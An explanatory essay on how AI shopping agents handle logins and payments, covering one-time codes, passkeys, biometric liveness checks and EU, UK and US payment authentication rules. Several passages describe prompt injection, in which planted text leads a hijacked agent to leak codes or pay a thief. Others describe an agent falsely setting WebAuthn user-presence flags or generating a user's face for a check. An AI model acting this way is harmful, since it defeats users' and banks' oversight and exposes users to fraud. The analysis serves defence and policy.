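For a user's own account, it is clearly better to have the user take over and enter the code, or to use a password manager that hides the code from the agent, than to give the agent access to her mailbox or authenticator secret. The agent loses little except the ability to log in while she is asleep.

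### Once the session is open

None of the options in the table protects against an attacker who controls a logged-in agent, because that attacker doesn't need a code. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts. After sign-in, only the agent's own safeguards limit what it does on the site. If the site is the user's email provider, a hijacked agent may be able to read codes sent there for her other accounts.

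Keeping codes from the agent still limits the damage if it is hijacked. Many sites ask for a fresh code before they let anyone change the password or the registered phone number. Without that code, the hijacked agent can't make those changes, and the attacker loses access when the session ends. If the agent can read the user's mailbox or compute codes, the attacker can use it to pass the check and lock the user out of her account.

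Wang and colleagues built a defence that works inside the session, a modified browser that tracks which site each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes it into a different site. In their tests it stopped every leak and slowed the agent by about 2 to 6%. But an agent that fetches an emailed code is supposed to carry data from one site to another, so the browser would interrupt the user at every such login, and she might as well enter the code herself.

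### Codes that people already share

People often read codes out to their spouses, carers and assistants, so it may seem odd to forbid an agent from using them too. NIST tells services not to stop several people from registering the same phone, such as a family phone that receives everyone's codes. That rule is for people who share a device but have their own accounts, not for one person logging in as another.

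The comparison holds in that a code has never proved who typed it. Some users would also benefit a great deal from an agent. A man who can no longer manage his own bills may rely on his daughter to log in for him, but another may have no such help nearby. An agent also has an advantage over some human helpers because it has no use for the money.

But a daughter who handles her father's login codes is harder to attack at scale than an AI agent. She can fall for a scam, but the scammer has to find and fool her, while one planted comment can reach every agent that opens the page. She is also unlikely to obey a Reddit comment telling her to post her father's code there.

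The comparison also depends on what the person shares. Typing one code into the chat is like reading one out to a husband at the checkout, and a user who is comfortable telling her husband has little reason to refuse the agent, provided she knows which site it is on. Giving the agent the authenticator secret is more like giving her husband a permanent copy of her phone, which few people do.

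## Passkeys, fingerprints and face checks

A user can't read out a fingerprint to her agent the way she can a one-time code. Whether the agent can still complete a biometric check depends on where the user's fingerprint or face is compared with the stored record.

At the ink shop's checkout, the user's phone checks her fingerprint itself, then uses a stored cryptographic key to respond to the shop's request. When she opens a bank account online, the bank may ask her to film her face so that a server can compare the video with her passport photo or an earlier picture. Software that controls the key could pass the shop's check without her fingerprint, but it would need a convincing video of her face to pass the bank's.

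An agent shouldn't do either. But a fingerprint or a touch can be a good way for the user to approve something the agent is about to do.

### How a passkey login works

The key on the phone is often a passkey, which the user usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard known as WebAuthn, defines how sites use passkeys. When the user sets one up, her device creates two linked keys. The private key makes signatures and stays with her device or password manager. The shop gets the public key, which can only check those signatures.

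A login then takes five steps:

1. The shop's server sends her browser a challenge, which is a random number that should be at least 16 bytes long. Each login gets a new one, so a thief can't reuse an old answer.
2. The browser adds the address of the site that asked, and passes a digest of both to the authenticator, meaning the phone, security key or password manager that holds the private key.
3. The authenticator asks her for a touch, a fingerprint, a face or a PIN.
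4. It signs the digest together with some data of its own, including a set of yes-or-no flags.
5. The shop checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge, address and flags are what it expected.

The signature is Sign(*k*, *A* ‖ *H*(*C*)). Here *k* is the private key, *A* is the authenticator's own data, *C* contains the challenge and the address, *H* is a function that shortens *C* to a fixed-length digest, and ‖ joins the two parts end to end.

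A passkey for the real shop won't work on a copy of its login page because the browser supplies the site's address. A prompt injection can cause an agent to type a one-time code on the wrong site, but a passkey login would fail there.

If the agent works in the user's own browser, a passkey login also hands control to the user. The agent clicks "sign in", a prompt appears on her device, and nothing happens until she responds. Passkeys are harder to use with a browser on a remote machine, because WebAuthn is generally designed for a phone or security key that is physically near the browser. W3C warns that people can be tricked into approving requests that somebody else started remotely. A developer who relays passkey prompts to a user's phone therefore needs to show her exactly which login she is approving.

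### What the two flags prove

Two of the flags concern the user. The user-present flag means somebody interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. The user-verified flag means the authenticator also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN.

The signature covers these flags, so the shop can tell that nobody changed them in transit, but not whether they were true when the authenticator set them. W3C describes a signature as the authenticator's assertion that it has established, "to the best of its ability", that the user is the one who created the passkey.

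Even an accurate flag doesn't identify a particular person. Several people may have enrolled fingerprints on one device or know its PIN, and WebAuthn treats them all as one user. The flag is also the same for a PIN as for a fingerprint. If a user has told her PIN to an agent that controls her whole computer, the agent might be able to type it, and the shop would receive the same flag as if she had used her finger.

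W3C also tells sites not to count the user-verified flag as a factor the first time a passkey sets it, because the site has no reason yet to trust whatever verified the user. The site should first ask for another factor of similar strength. This matters for agents because someone who hijacks a logged-in agent could try to add their own passkey to the account.

### Passkeys that software holds

The flags are most believable when the private key sits in a chip that never releases it, but many passkeys aren't stored that way. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) describes how services such as Apple's iCloud Keychain and Google Password Manager copy passkeys between a user's devices, so that losing a phone doesn't lock them out of their accounts.

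*Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) explains how copying passkeys between devices makes them less secure. A synced passkey can't stay isolated in secure hardware, so malware has a better chance of stealing it from memory. An attacker could also break into the account used to sync it. Google asks for a PIN or the screen lock of an Android device before copying passkeys to a new device, but some providers ask only for a master password. A user who gives an agent that password may also have given it all her passkeys.

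WebAuthn has two more flags, which show whether a passkey can be backed up and whether it currently is. A bank could use them to ask for extra evidence when a key can be copied. But the authenticator sets these flags too, so they are only as reliable as the authenticator's software.

W3C's standard allows an authenticator to exist only as software, or to keep its keys on a server. It also defines a virtual authenticator for website testing, which testers can set to grant every request for consent and pass every verification. An agent's developer could run similar software with its own passkey on the user's account. That software could then log in without the user there, with the flags for user presence and user verification both set.

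Those flags would be false, because W3C defines the gesture behind them as a physical interaction between a user and an authenticator. When the agent ticked "verify you are human", its defenders could argue about what the words meant, but the standard defines what these flags mean, and the software signs them.

Giving an agent its own passkey has advantages over sharing a password, since the user can cancel the agent's key without affecting her own, and a fake site can't collect it. The developer could also argue that she agreed to the arrangement when she set up the key. But that agreement doesn't show that she took part in a later login. Authsignal's *NIST supplementary guidelines for passkeys April 2024 part 1* reports that NIST's guidance at the time counted unlocking a synced passkey as evidence of authentication intent, because the login couldn't proceed without the user's active participation.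 That reasoning fails if the agent can unlock the passkey without her.

If no user is present, software that reports accurately would leave the user-presence and user-verification flags unset. The login should then fail, because a WebAuthn login includes a test of presence or verification. The standard gives an agent no way to report that its user authorised it earlier but is now absent. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes passkeys, announced a working group to develop standards for how agents authenticate. Its stated aims include letting agents sign in for users without holding the users' raw credentials.

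### What attestation adds

A site can use attestation, a signed statement about a device's origin, to learn what kind of authenticator the user has. When the user registers a new passkey, the device signs it with a separate key, which the manufacturer has certified. A bank can then confirm that the passkey belongs to a certain model of security key, and check elsewhere whether that model ever signs without a touch.

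Attestation doesn't show whose finger touched the key. On its own, it also doesn't show that the device is the one the user meant to register, because an attacker who interferes with registration can substitute a genuine device of their own.

| Where the private key is | What the site can establish | Could the flags report a person who isn't there? |
|---|---|---|
| Security key with attestation | The model and its maker | Only if the device is faulty or compromised |
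| Synced passkey without attestation | Little beyond what the authenticator reports about itself | Yes, if someone steals the key or the software misreports |
| Server run by the agent's developer, without attestation | The same | Yes, whenever the developer chooses |

A site can't reliably tell apart the cases in the last two rows, and most shops will have to accept this. NIST recommends attestation for federal agencies' own staff but says public sites should not block synced passkeys that lack it. Few consumer products offer attestation, and a site that required it would probably drive people back to texted codes, which are easier to phish. An employer can be stricter because it chooses which keys its staff use.

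For an ordinary shop, a passkey login is strong evidence that the right key was used and decent evidence that a person took part. The evidence that a person took part depends on developers not building agents that set the flags for user presence and verification themselves.

### Face and voice checks at a distance

A remote face check has to confirm that the face matches the picture on file and that a live person is in front of the camera. Engineers call the second part liveness detection. Much of it is presentation-attack detection, which looks for things an impostor might show the camera, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video playing on another screen.

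An injection attack gets around this by replacing the camera's video with a digital one. Nothing is in front of the lens, so there may be no screen edge or mask for the software to detect. A service has to look for signs that the video didn't come from the camera.

NIST's limit of one wrong match in 10,000 doesn't cover deliberate fakes. The August 2024 draft of its login rules recommended that a system accept fewer than 15% of attempts using fakes, according to comments on the draft by FaceTec, a company that sells face checks. That limit is 1,500 times looser. If each of an attacker's tries independently had a 15% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in three tries would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%.

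The 15% figure is the maximum in a draft, so it doesn't show how often fakes get past systems in use, and good systems may do far better. The draft only recommended presentation-attack detection for logins, while its companion rules for checking a new customer's identity required it. FaceTec asked NIST to require it for both. The company would benefit from stricter rules, but it is odd to protect an account more carefully when it is opened than at every later login.

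Standards for injected video are newer. The current edition of NIST's guidelines adds controls against injection attacks and forged media. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against those guidelines, has added injection-attack detection to its criteria. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* describes an independent laboratory's test of one company's product against a European standard. A certificate shows that a product coped with the attacks the laboratory tried, but attacks keep changing.

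Companies that sell liveness checks often cite famous frauds. Microsoft's *Beyond credentials verifying the human* (2026), which promotes iProov's product, mentions a deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, and operatives who used deepfake filters in remote job interviews to get into more than 300 companies. These cases show that generated faces can fool people on a video call, but they are weak evidence about liveness software, which looks for different things than people do.

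Voice checks, where a bank compares a caller's voice with an earlier recording, have a similar problem. A fake has less to imitate, because a phone line carries only sound.

### Why a generated face differs from a relayed code

Suppose a user asks her agent to open a savings account, and the bank asks for a video of her face. She is on a train and looks terrible, so the agent offers to generate one from her holiday photos, and she agrees. She is who she claims to be and she wants the account, so it may seem that nobody loses anything.

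When an agent relays a code, the code is still the one the bank sent to the customer's phone. A generated video of the customer is false evidence, because the bank asked whether she was in front of a camera and she wasn't. The bank is still right to believe that she wanted the request made. But a bank that cashes a cheque with a forged signature is also right about the account holder if she meant to write it, and no bank would want its customers to do this.

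Her consent doesn't help the bank either, because the bank can't tell that she gave it. A thief could make much the same video from the same holiday photos, and the bank's software would probably accept it if it accepts hers. A service that makes convincing faces for consenting users would be just as useful to people who lie about having consent.

An authenticator secret also lets an agent produce fresh evidence without the user, which is one reason not to hand it over. But the ability to imitate a user's face is more dangerous, because she can't change her face and the agent could try any service that has her picture. A stolen secret works for only one account, and she can replace it in a few minutes. Banks also use face checks to let customers back in after they lose a phone or forget a password, so someone who hijacks the agent may be able to use one to get around her other protections.

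An agent should therefore never generate its user's face, voice or fingerprint for a check, even if she asks. It can upload a passport scan she has given it, because the document is real. A user who has lost her speech can also talk to her bank through a synthetic copy of her old voice, because she is using it to communicate. The bank can verify her another way as long as it knows the voice is synthetic.

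### A touch to approve one action

Biometrics and security keys are more useful to agents when they bring the person back at the right moment. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for* that a biometric check should establish that the person is present and link their deliberate approval to a specific action. Several products released or announced in 2026 try to do this.

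Yubico (2026), which makes security keys, released firmware in July that can sign the details of an action. Suppose an agent prepares a £240 payment to a plumber. The software computes a digest of the payee, the amount, the action and a single-use number. The user touches her key, which signs the digest. If a hijacked agent then changes the payee or one digit of the amount, the signature no longer matches, and the bank's software can refuse the payment. Yubico's *Code and connections* describes several systems of this kind that developers built at a company hackathon.

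An ordinary passkey signs a random challenge, so only the bank's records connect her touch to the plumber. That may be enough for the bank, but an outside investigator would have to trust those records.

Yubico's method has limits too. A touch alone shows only that somebody was at the key. Without a PIN or a fingerprint as well, the site has little evidence of who it was. That falls short of the claim in Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware-backed authorization for AI agent workflows* that the result proves a "specific, physically present human" approved the action.

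Another problem is that a typical security key has no display, so the user reads the payment details on a computer that the agent may control. A hijacked agent could show her the plumber's name while the key signs a payment to a thief, and the signature would still be valid. HARP, a proposed approval protocol for coding agents, is motivated by the same problem with "approve" buttons inside software that the agent controls.

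It helps to send the approval request through a separate channel. A post on Yubico's site, co-written by Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, describes a system that sends the request directly to the person in charge, with text such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". That person reviews it and then taps a security key. *OASNT* (2026), a draft internet standard, would go further by having secure hardware sign both the action and the text the device displayed. An investigator could then establish what was on the screen, but not whether anyone read it.

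One touch of a security key can also authorise many actions. One hackathon project used a single touch to authorise a fleet of agents for a period. That may suit a company running harmless jobs, but a bank shouldn't assume that a signature from a security key means a person considered that particular payment.

The technology isn't finished either. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* marks the signing feature as preview only, and self-issued (2026), a blog about identity standards, lists it among the remaining work now that the latest version of WebAuthn is complete.

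Token, another hardware company, puts a gateway between a business's agents and its systems. SecurityBrief reports that the gateway sorts each request into allow, gate or deny. Low-risk requests go through, while each gated request needs a live fingerprint from an authorised person, valid only for that transaction. Token suggests gating payments, deletions and changes to access rights. The protection fails if a dangerous request is sorted into "allow", because no person reviews it, or if the agent has another route, such as a browser already logged in to the bank.

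iProov's approach could work without a special device. McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes a proposed format in which a provider states that a person was present and approved one machine-readable action. A site would be trusting the provider's word, and if the provider used a remote face check, the site would also inherit the risk of injected video.

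World ID, a system for proving that someone is a unique human, lets an agent carry proof that it is linked to a verified person. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins more responsibility* explains that the aim is to stop a few people from overwhelming a site with agents. This helps sites limit free trials or restaurant bookings. The proof doesn't show that the person is present or wants a particular purchase, so a site that needs approval still has to ask for it.

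### Users who can't complete the biometric step

Some people have no usable fingerprints, can't hold a finger still, or can't line up their face with a camera they can't see. Passkeys give them another option, because WebAuthn accepts a PIN wherever it accepts a fingerprint. NIST notes that the PIN stays on the device, so it doesn't expose the user to the risks of an ordinary password.

A user who also can't type a PIN by hand may enter it with an eye-tracking keyboard or a switch. She still decides to enter it, even though software presses the keys. If an agent stored the PIN and entered it whenever a page required it, the agent would be making that decision, and the same PIN may unlock every passkey on the device. Adding a relative's fingerprint to the phone is safer than letting an agent store the PIN, but it also gives the relative access to everything the phone unlocks. A separate login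 for the helper is better where the site allows one.

Remote face checks are harder to work around. A person with facial paralysis may be unable to smile or blink on request, and a blind user may fail several times without knowing why. An agent can describe the picture and tell her where to move the phone, since the camera still films her. It can also check whether the bank offers a branch visit or a call with staff, and book one. If the bank offers no alternative, the agent should tell her so and help her complain. It still shouldn't generate the video for her, because the bank couldn't then tell her from an impostor.

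## Payments under strong customer authentication rules

In the EU and the UK, a bank usually has to check that the account holder is making an online payment. An AI agent that enters the account holder's code will often be able to complete the payment. Lawyers disagree about whether the bank has then authenticated her, and she may have trouble getting her money back if someone hijacks the agent. She can mostly avoid the problem for small or regular purchases, because banks may skip some checks and she can authenticate once for a series of payments.

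### When a bank must check

The EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015 (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication (SCA), and the UK kept the requirement after leaving the EU. Banks, card issuers and other payment firms must apply SCA when a payer accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to obtain at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows (knowledge), has (possession) or is (inherence). The check must produce an authentication code that the bank accepts only once. This may be six digits in a text message, or a longer code that a banking app creates and sends without displaying it. After no more than five failed attempts in a row, the bank must block further attempts, at least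 temporarily.

The pieces of evidence must be independent, so that a thief who gets one can't use it to defeat the other. If both are on one phone, the bank has to keep them in separate secure parts of the software and watch for tampering. An agent that holds a banking password and can read the user's texts undoes this separation. But the duty falls on the bank, which can't control where a customer puts her password, so a customer who gives an agent this access doesn't necessarily put the bank in breach.

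Remote payments have an extra requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working. When a user approves a €42 payment to her grocer, a thief can't use that code to take €420 or to send the €42 to himself.

The regulation lets a payer approve a batch of payments with a single code, specific to the total and to the payees she has named. If her bank offers this, an agent could put together orders from a grocer, a butcher and a pharmacy and ask her to authenticate once for all three.

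### Whether typing the code authenticates the payer

Suppose an agent orders €42 of groceries for a user. The bank texts her the amount, the grocer's name and a code. The agent can read her messages, so it types in the code while she is in the shower.

One can reasonably argue that the bank has authenticated her. PSD2 defines authentication as a procedure that lets the bank verify either the user's identity or the valid use of a payment instrument, such as a card. The bank ran its procedure and reached the correct result. She wanted the groceries, and the agent was her tool, much as Perplexity's Assistant was the shopper's tool in the Amazon case.

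The argument against letting agents complete these checks seems stronger. PSD2 describes knowledge as something only the user knows, and possession as something only the user possesses. If an agent can supply both, neither description fits. The bank must also make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and an agent that reads the text message for the payer defeats the purpose of sending it. A defender could reply that many people type the code without reading the rest of the message, and nobody thinks the bank has failed to authenticate them. But those people had a chance to notice a wrong amount, which a user who is away while the agent enters the code does not have.

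Payment lawyers disagree about how much has to change. According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), no current rule explicitly covers authentication that isn't started by a human, so firms may need to ask regulators for guidance. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* predicts new rules, because strong customer authentication was designed for payments that humans start and the existing exemptions offer only limited alternatives. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) treats the existing law as workable. It argues that PSD2 already applies to agents' payments, and that the task is to delegate authority within limits and keep evidence of what the user allowed.

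The three firms' positions are more similar than they seem, since none proposes that an agent pose as the user by entering her code. Osborne Clarke wants the bank to recognise the agent, know what it may buy, and bring the user back for any purchase outside those limits. Freshfields suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, as proof that the user completed strong customer authentication earlier.

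Such a token runs into dynamic linking. If it covers "groceries, up to €60 a week", it fixes neither the amount nor the payee, and the regulation requires a code specific to both. Under today's rules it would therefore work best for payments that an exemption already covers. (How card networks and others build such tokens is a separate subject.)

A bank can also fail to authenticate a payment that the user did authorise. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. A user who tells her agent to buy €42 of groceries has consented in the everyday sense, but perhaps not in the agreed form, because her bank's terms may well require her to enter the code herself. The difference won't matter to anyone unless something goes wrong with the order.

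### Payments that can skip the check

The regulation lets banks skip SCA for some payments at a distance. Four of these exemptions could help a shopper with an agent:

- Low-value payments, of up to €30 each, until a running limit is reached.
- Payments to a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries. The payer must pass SCA when she creates or changes the list.
- Recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee, after SCA on the first.
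- Payments that the provider's risk analysis rates as low risk.

A bank *may* skip the check in these cases but never has to, so an agent can't insist on it.

Consider two people whose agents order groceries every week. One spends €24 each time and the other €42, and both authenticate their first order.

The low-value rule, Article 16, sets three conditions. The payment must not exceed €30. The payer's previous remote payments since the last SCA must not exceed €100 in total, *or* there must be no more than five of them. The joining words are "and" after the first condition and "or" after the second, so a payment has to meet the first condition and either of the others. (Somebody could group the words differently and conclude that a €5,000 payment has a "low value" as long as it is one of the first few. That can't be what the drafters meant.)

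The rule counts only previous payments, so the order that takes the total past €100 can still go through without a check. The table shows what happens to the €24 order if the account has no other remote payments.

| Week | Previous total since last SCA | Previous payments since last SCA | Within €100? | Within five payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | SCA applied | SCA applied |
| 2 | €0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
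| 3 | €24 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | €48 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | €72 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | €96 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | €120 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 8 | €144 | 6 | No | No |

A bank asks for SCA in week 7 if it tracks the €100 limit, but can wait until week 8 if it tracks the number of payments. In week 8 the order fails both tests, so the exemption runs out. Either way, the shopper authenticates eight or nine times a year instead of 52, and her agent can do the rest of the shopping without her. A cautious bank might include the current order in its total and so ask in week 6.

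The €42 order never qualifies because it exceeds €30. In the UK the ceiling is £25, according to *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021) in the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms there.

If one person places both orders from the same account, authenticating the €42 order restarts the count for the €24 order each time, so the smaller order may never need a check of its own.

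The person with the €42 order could also use the recurring exemption if the order is a vegetable box that costs exactly €42 every week. The exemption applies after the first payment. It wouldn't cover an ordinary basket of groceries, because the amount has to stay the same and grocery prices change.

The trusted-beneficiaries exemption suits groceries better because it has no limit on the amount. She adds the grocer to her list once, with SCA, and her bank can then accept the weekly orders without it. A hijacked agent could still order €300 of whisky from the grocer, but this exemption wouldn't help it pay a stranger. She should be more careful about adding a large marketplace, where a thief may be one of the sellers or could get the agent to buy gift cards.

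The exemption for risk analysis could also apply to the €42 order. The regulation's annex allows it for card payments of up to €100 if the provider's fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, and sets lower maximum rates for larger payments. The provider must also check each payment as it happens, and can't use the exemption if it finds abnormal spending, an abnormal location or unusual information about the payer's device.

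An agent may well look abnormal, especially if it runs on a company's server rather than in the user's own browser. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems also raise an alert when several payments arrive in quick succession, which can easily happen when an agent shops efficiently.

### Letting the shop start the payment

SCA applies when the payer starts a payment, so it doesn't cover payments that the merchant starts, which payment firms call merchant-initiated transactions. For example, a gym may charge a member's card each month under an agreement she made when she joined.

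*An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) explains why an agent's purchases won't count as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will replace most of PSD2, even if the user authenticates once beforehand. When a customer tells an agent to buy something, the customer has triggered the payment. Her instructions also usually go to the agent, whereas the planned definition requires an agreement between the payer and the shop. Shops' payment software can label an agent's purchase as merchant-initiated, but the label reflects only the shop's view of the payment.

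Berryman writes as a practitioner, and no court has tested the argument, but the new regulation supports it. The compromise published by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, exempts these payments only if they happen without any interaction or involvement of the payer. According to its preamble, firms have abused the category to avoid SCA.

A standing agreement with the shop does work. The person with the €42 order could agree that her grocer will send a box each week and charge up to €60 for it, and authenticate that agreement once. The grocer then starts each payment, so the agent has no code to enter. The arrangement becomes doubtful if the agent fills the basket and presses "order" every week, because the payer is then arguably involved in each payment through her agent. It is safer for the agent only to change a box that the grocer would send anyway.

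The Council's text would allow a similar arrangement for bank transfers. A payer could authenticate an agreement that lets her bank make repeated transfers at the payee's request, including in varying amounts, as long as the conditions are set out in advance. According to the preamble, this should be available from the day the regulation enters into force, well before most of the other rules apply.

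She also keeps some protection if the shop charges too much. PSD2 gives a payer eight weeks to request a refund of a payment that the payee started, if the agreement didn't fix the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. A €420 charge for a €42 box would qualify unless she had placed an unusually large order.

### Who bears the loss

PSD2 requires users to take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe, and to tell the bank promptly if someone misuses them. If a user didn't authorise a payment, her bank must refund it by the end of the next business day unless it suspects her of fraud, as The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used her card or login. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or failed in her duties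 deliberately or through gross negligence.

The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that somebody entered the right code isn't necessarily enough to prove that the user authorised the payment or was grossly negligent.

Suppose a prompt injection makes an agent send €900 to a thief. Her position depends on how the agent got the code.

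If the customer has only ever typed one-time codes into the chat, the thief can't reuse an old one, because it was valid only for a €42 payment to the grocer. To take €900, he needs a new code, and the message containing it will show her that amount and a payee she has never seen. If she copies the code into the chat without reading the message, the bank has a good argument that she was grossly negligent.

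If the agent can read her messages, she may see nothing until the money is gone. She never agreed to pay the thief, so the payment is probably unauthorised. But the bank can point out that she deliberately gave a program permanent access to her codes. She can reply that she meant to buy groceries, and that sharing codes for that purpose isn't a deliberate failure to protect them. She loses at most €50 if the bank can prove only ordinary carelessness, but €900 if it proves intent or gross negligence.

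The Council's text suggests how a court might see this. It describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping credentials next to the card in a form that others can easily read. Giving an agent a saved card and an open inbox is uncomfortably similar. Other factors in the text favour the user, including how new and complex the fraud was and whether the bank gave clear and specific warnings. A bank that has plainly told its customers not to let agents read their codes will have a better case than one that hasn't. It can't get the same result through small print, because the text makes contract terms void if they increase the consumer's burden of proof.

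Under PSD2, if the bank doesn't require strong customer authentication, the payer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. Someone whose agent makes a rogue €24 payment under the low-value exemption should get all of it back, even if she was careless. If the agent completes the check for her on a €42 payment, the bank gains an argument for making her bear the loss. For a user who wants fewer interruptions, using an exemption is therefore safer than giving the agent her codes.

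Agents can also lose users' money by mistake, with no thief involved. Pinsent Masons considers a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month and doesn't approve individual purchases. It is unclear which purchases would count as unauthorised, and whether the user, the developer, the payment firm or the shop would be liable for a mistake. The law firm suggests that regulators ask first whether the user authorised the agent to act at all, and then whether the particular purchase stayed within the user's limits. Whoever deployed the agent might bear some responsibility for keeping purchases within those limits.

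Freshfields draws an analogy with the UK's rules on scams where the victim makes the transfer. The sending bank must reimburse most of these victims, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. If regulators applied the same approach to agents, banks could face large bills, because an agent can make many payments quickly. In the meantime, Freshfields advises banks to share the risk by contract with agents' developers.

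### How US law differs

The US has no general equivalent of SCA. Transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, fall under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Credit cards have separate rules.

Regulation E protects careless consumers more than PSD2 does. If a thief uses a lost or stolen card or login, a consumer who reports the loss within two business days of discovering it is liable for no more than $50. If she reports it later, the limit is normally $500, although she can lose more if she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer on her statement within 60 days. Under the official commentary, negligence can't increase her liability, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

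It is harsher on consumers who share access on purpose. A transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. If she gave someone the means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. She is fully liable for those transfers, even if the person goes beyond what she allowed, as a relative or co-worker does in the commentary's example.

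If courts treat an agent like the relative, a user who hands over her login and codes pays for whatever the agent does with them, including a $420 order she didn't ask for. Treating the agent as her tool may not help, because a bank could argue that she started the transfer herself and so Regulation E doesn't protect her at all.

A hijacking is harder to classify. The commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained access from the consumer by fraud or robbery. If a user's agent obeys a comment planted by a thief, she can argue that the thief defrauded her, while the bank can argue that he only fooled the program she had given access to. Her argument seems stronger, because she never chose to give the thief anything. She should still cancel the agent's access and tell her bank as soon as she notices the hijacking.

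American banks have begun to discuss the problem. PYMNTS's *Fed's Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026) reports the views of Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve. In November, a panel at a banking conference considered who should pay when an agent exceeds a shopper's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

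### What happened to shared bank logins

European regulators have dealt with a similar case before, in which software logged in to bank accounts for customers. In the 2000s, firms such as Sofort in Germany began letting customers pay online shops straight from their bank accounts. The customer typed her banking login and a one-time code into the firm's page, and the firm's software logged in to her bank as her and made the transfer. Other firms used the same method to collect people's balances and transactions in one place.

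Banks said it was unsafe for customers to enter PINs and codes on other companies' pages, and their terms forbade it. They were also protecting their own payment business. In 2016, Germany's competition authority found that terms the country's banks had drawn up together unlawfully restricted competition. Banks may therefore ban code sharing for commercial reasons as well as for security, and developers of agents will probably raise this point with them.

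PSD2 allowed payment-initiation firms, which start payments from a customer's bank account, and account-information firms, which read her account data, but required both to get a licence. Both must identify themselves to the bank, protect the customer's credentials and carry insurance or a similar guarantee. If a payment-initiation firm is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the firm.

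Since September 2019, the European Commission's regulation has required banks to give these firms secure access. A bank can either build a dedicated interface, which connects its computers to the firms', or let the firms use its customer website if they identify themselves. A dedicated interface must work as well as the customer website, and the bank must not use it to obstruct the firms. If the interface fails, the bank must let the firms use the customer website instead, unless the regulator has exempted it. A failure may be presumed when five requests in a row each go unanswered for 30 seconds.

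The licensed firms still can't pass SCA for the customer. They ask the bank to start its own check, which the customer completes, often in the bank's app. For account information, the bank then doesn't repeat the check for up to 180 days, but a payment needs a fresh check unless an exemption applies. The PSR continues this approach. According to A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, it makes dedicated interfaces the default, bans twelve specific obstacles, and gives customers a dashboard where they can revoke a firm's access.

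Agents could follow the same path as payment-initiation firms, with a recognised identity, their own connection to the bank, and a company that pays when it is at fault. But a payment-initiation firm's software carries out a payment the customer has already chosen, while an agent may choose the shop, the goods and the amount. Text written by a stranger can influence all three choices, and a licence and a secure connection won't prevent that.

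Some developers may already need a licence. PSD2 defines payment initiation as starting a payment order, at the user's request, from an account held at another provider. An agent that logs in to a user's bank to pay her plumber seems to do this. Osborne Clarke lists who is really providing the payment service among the main questions to settle. A developer can reduce this risk by leaving bank payments to a licensed firm.

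### Rules on the way

The PSR is nearly finished. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. The Portugal Brief reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December.

Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. In April, Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) projected a start date in the first half of 2028, but if the EU publishes the regulation in January 2027, the date will be October or November 2028. Until then, PSD2 and the current exemptions remain in place.

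The Council's text keeps the core of SCA, including dynamic linking, but makes several other changes that affect people who use agents. Customers will be able to set a maximum amount per payment or per period. If someone raises the limit through an app or by phone, the change takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. A hijacked agent that can read codes might pass the SCA check on the change, but the user might notice before the higher limit takes effect.

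Banks will also need to do more than show that the customer passed a check. Berryman (2026) explains in *The monitoring you have to prove* that a bank would have to refund a fraudulent payment if it can't show that it monitored the payment. That would help a user whose agent entered the right code for the wrong person.

Another new refund covers consumers who are manipulated by someone pretending to be their bank. It probably won't help with most prompt injections, since the attacker can pretend to be a shop or not impersonate anyone. If planted text did imitate the bank, a court would have to decide whether fooling the agent counts as manipulating the consumer.

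Banks' duty to offer every customer a free method that suits her situation may be the best change for users who rely on an agent because they can't manage SCA themselves. Banks must also help anyone who needs it, and in general can't make SCA depend on owning a smartphone. A blind customer could then ask her bank for a check she can complete, and wouldn't have to give an agent her codes.

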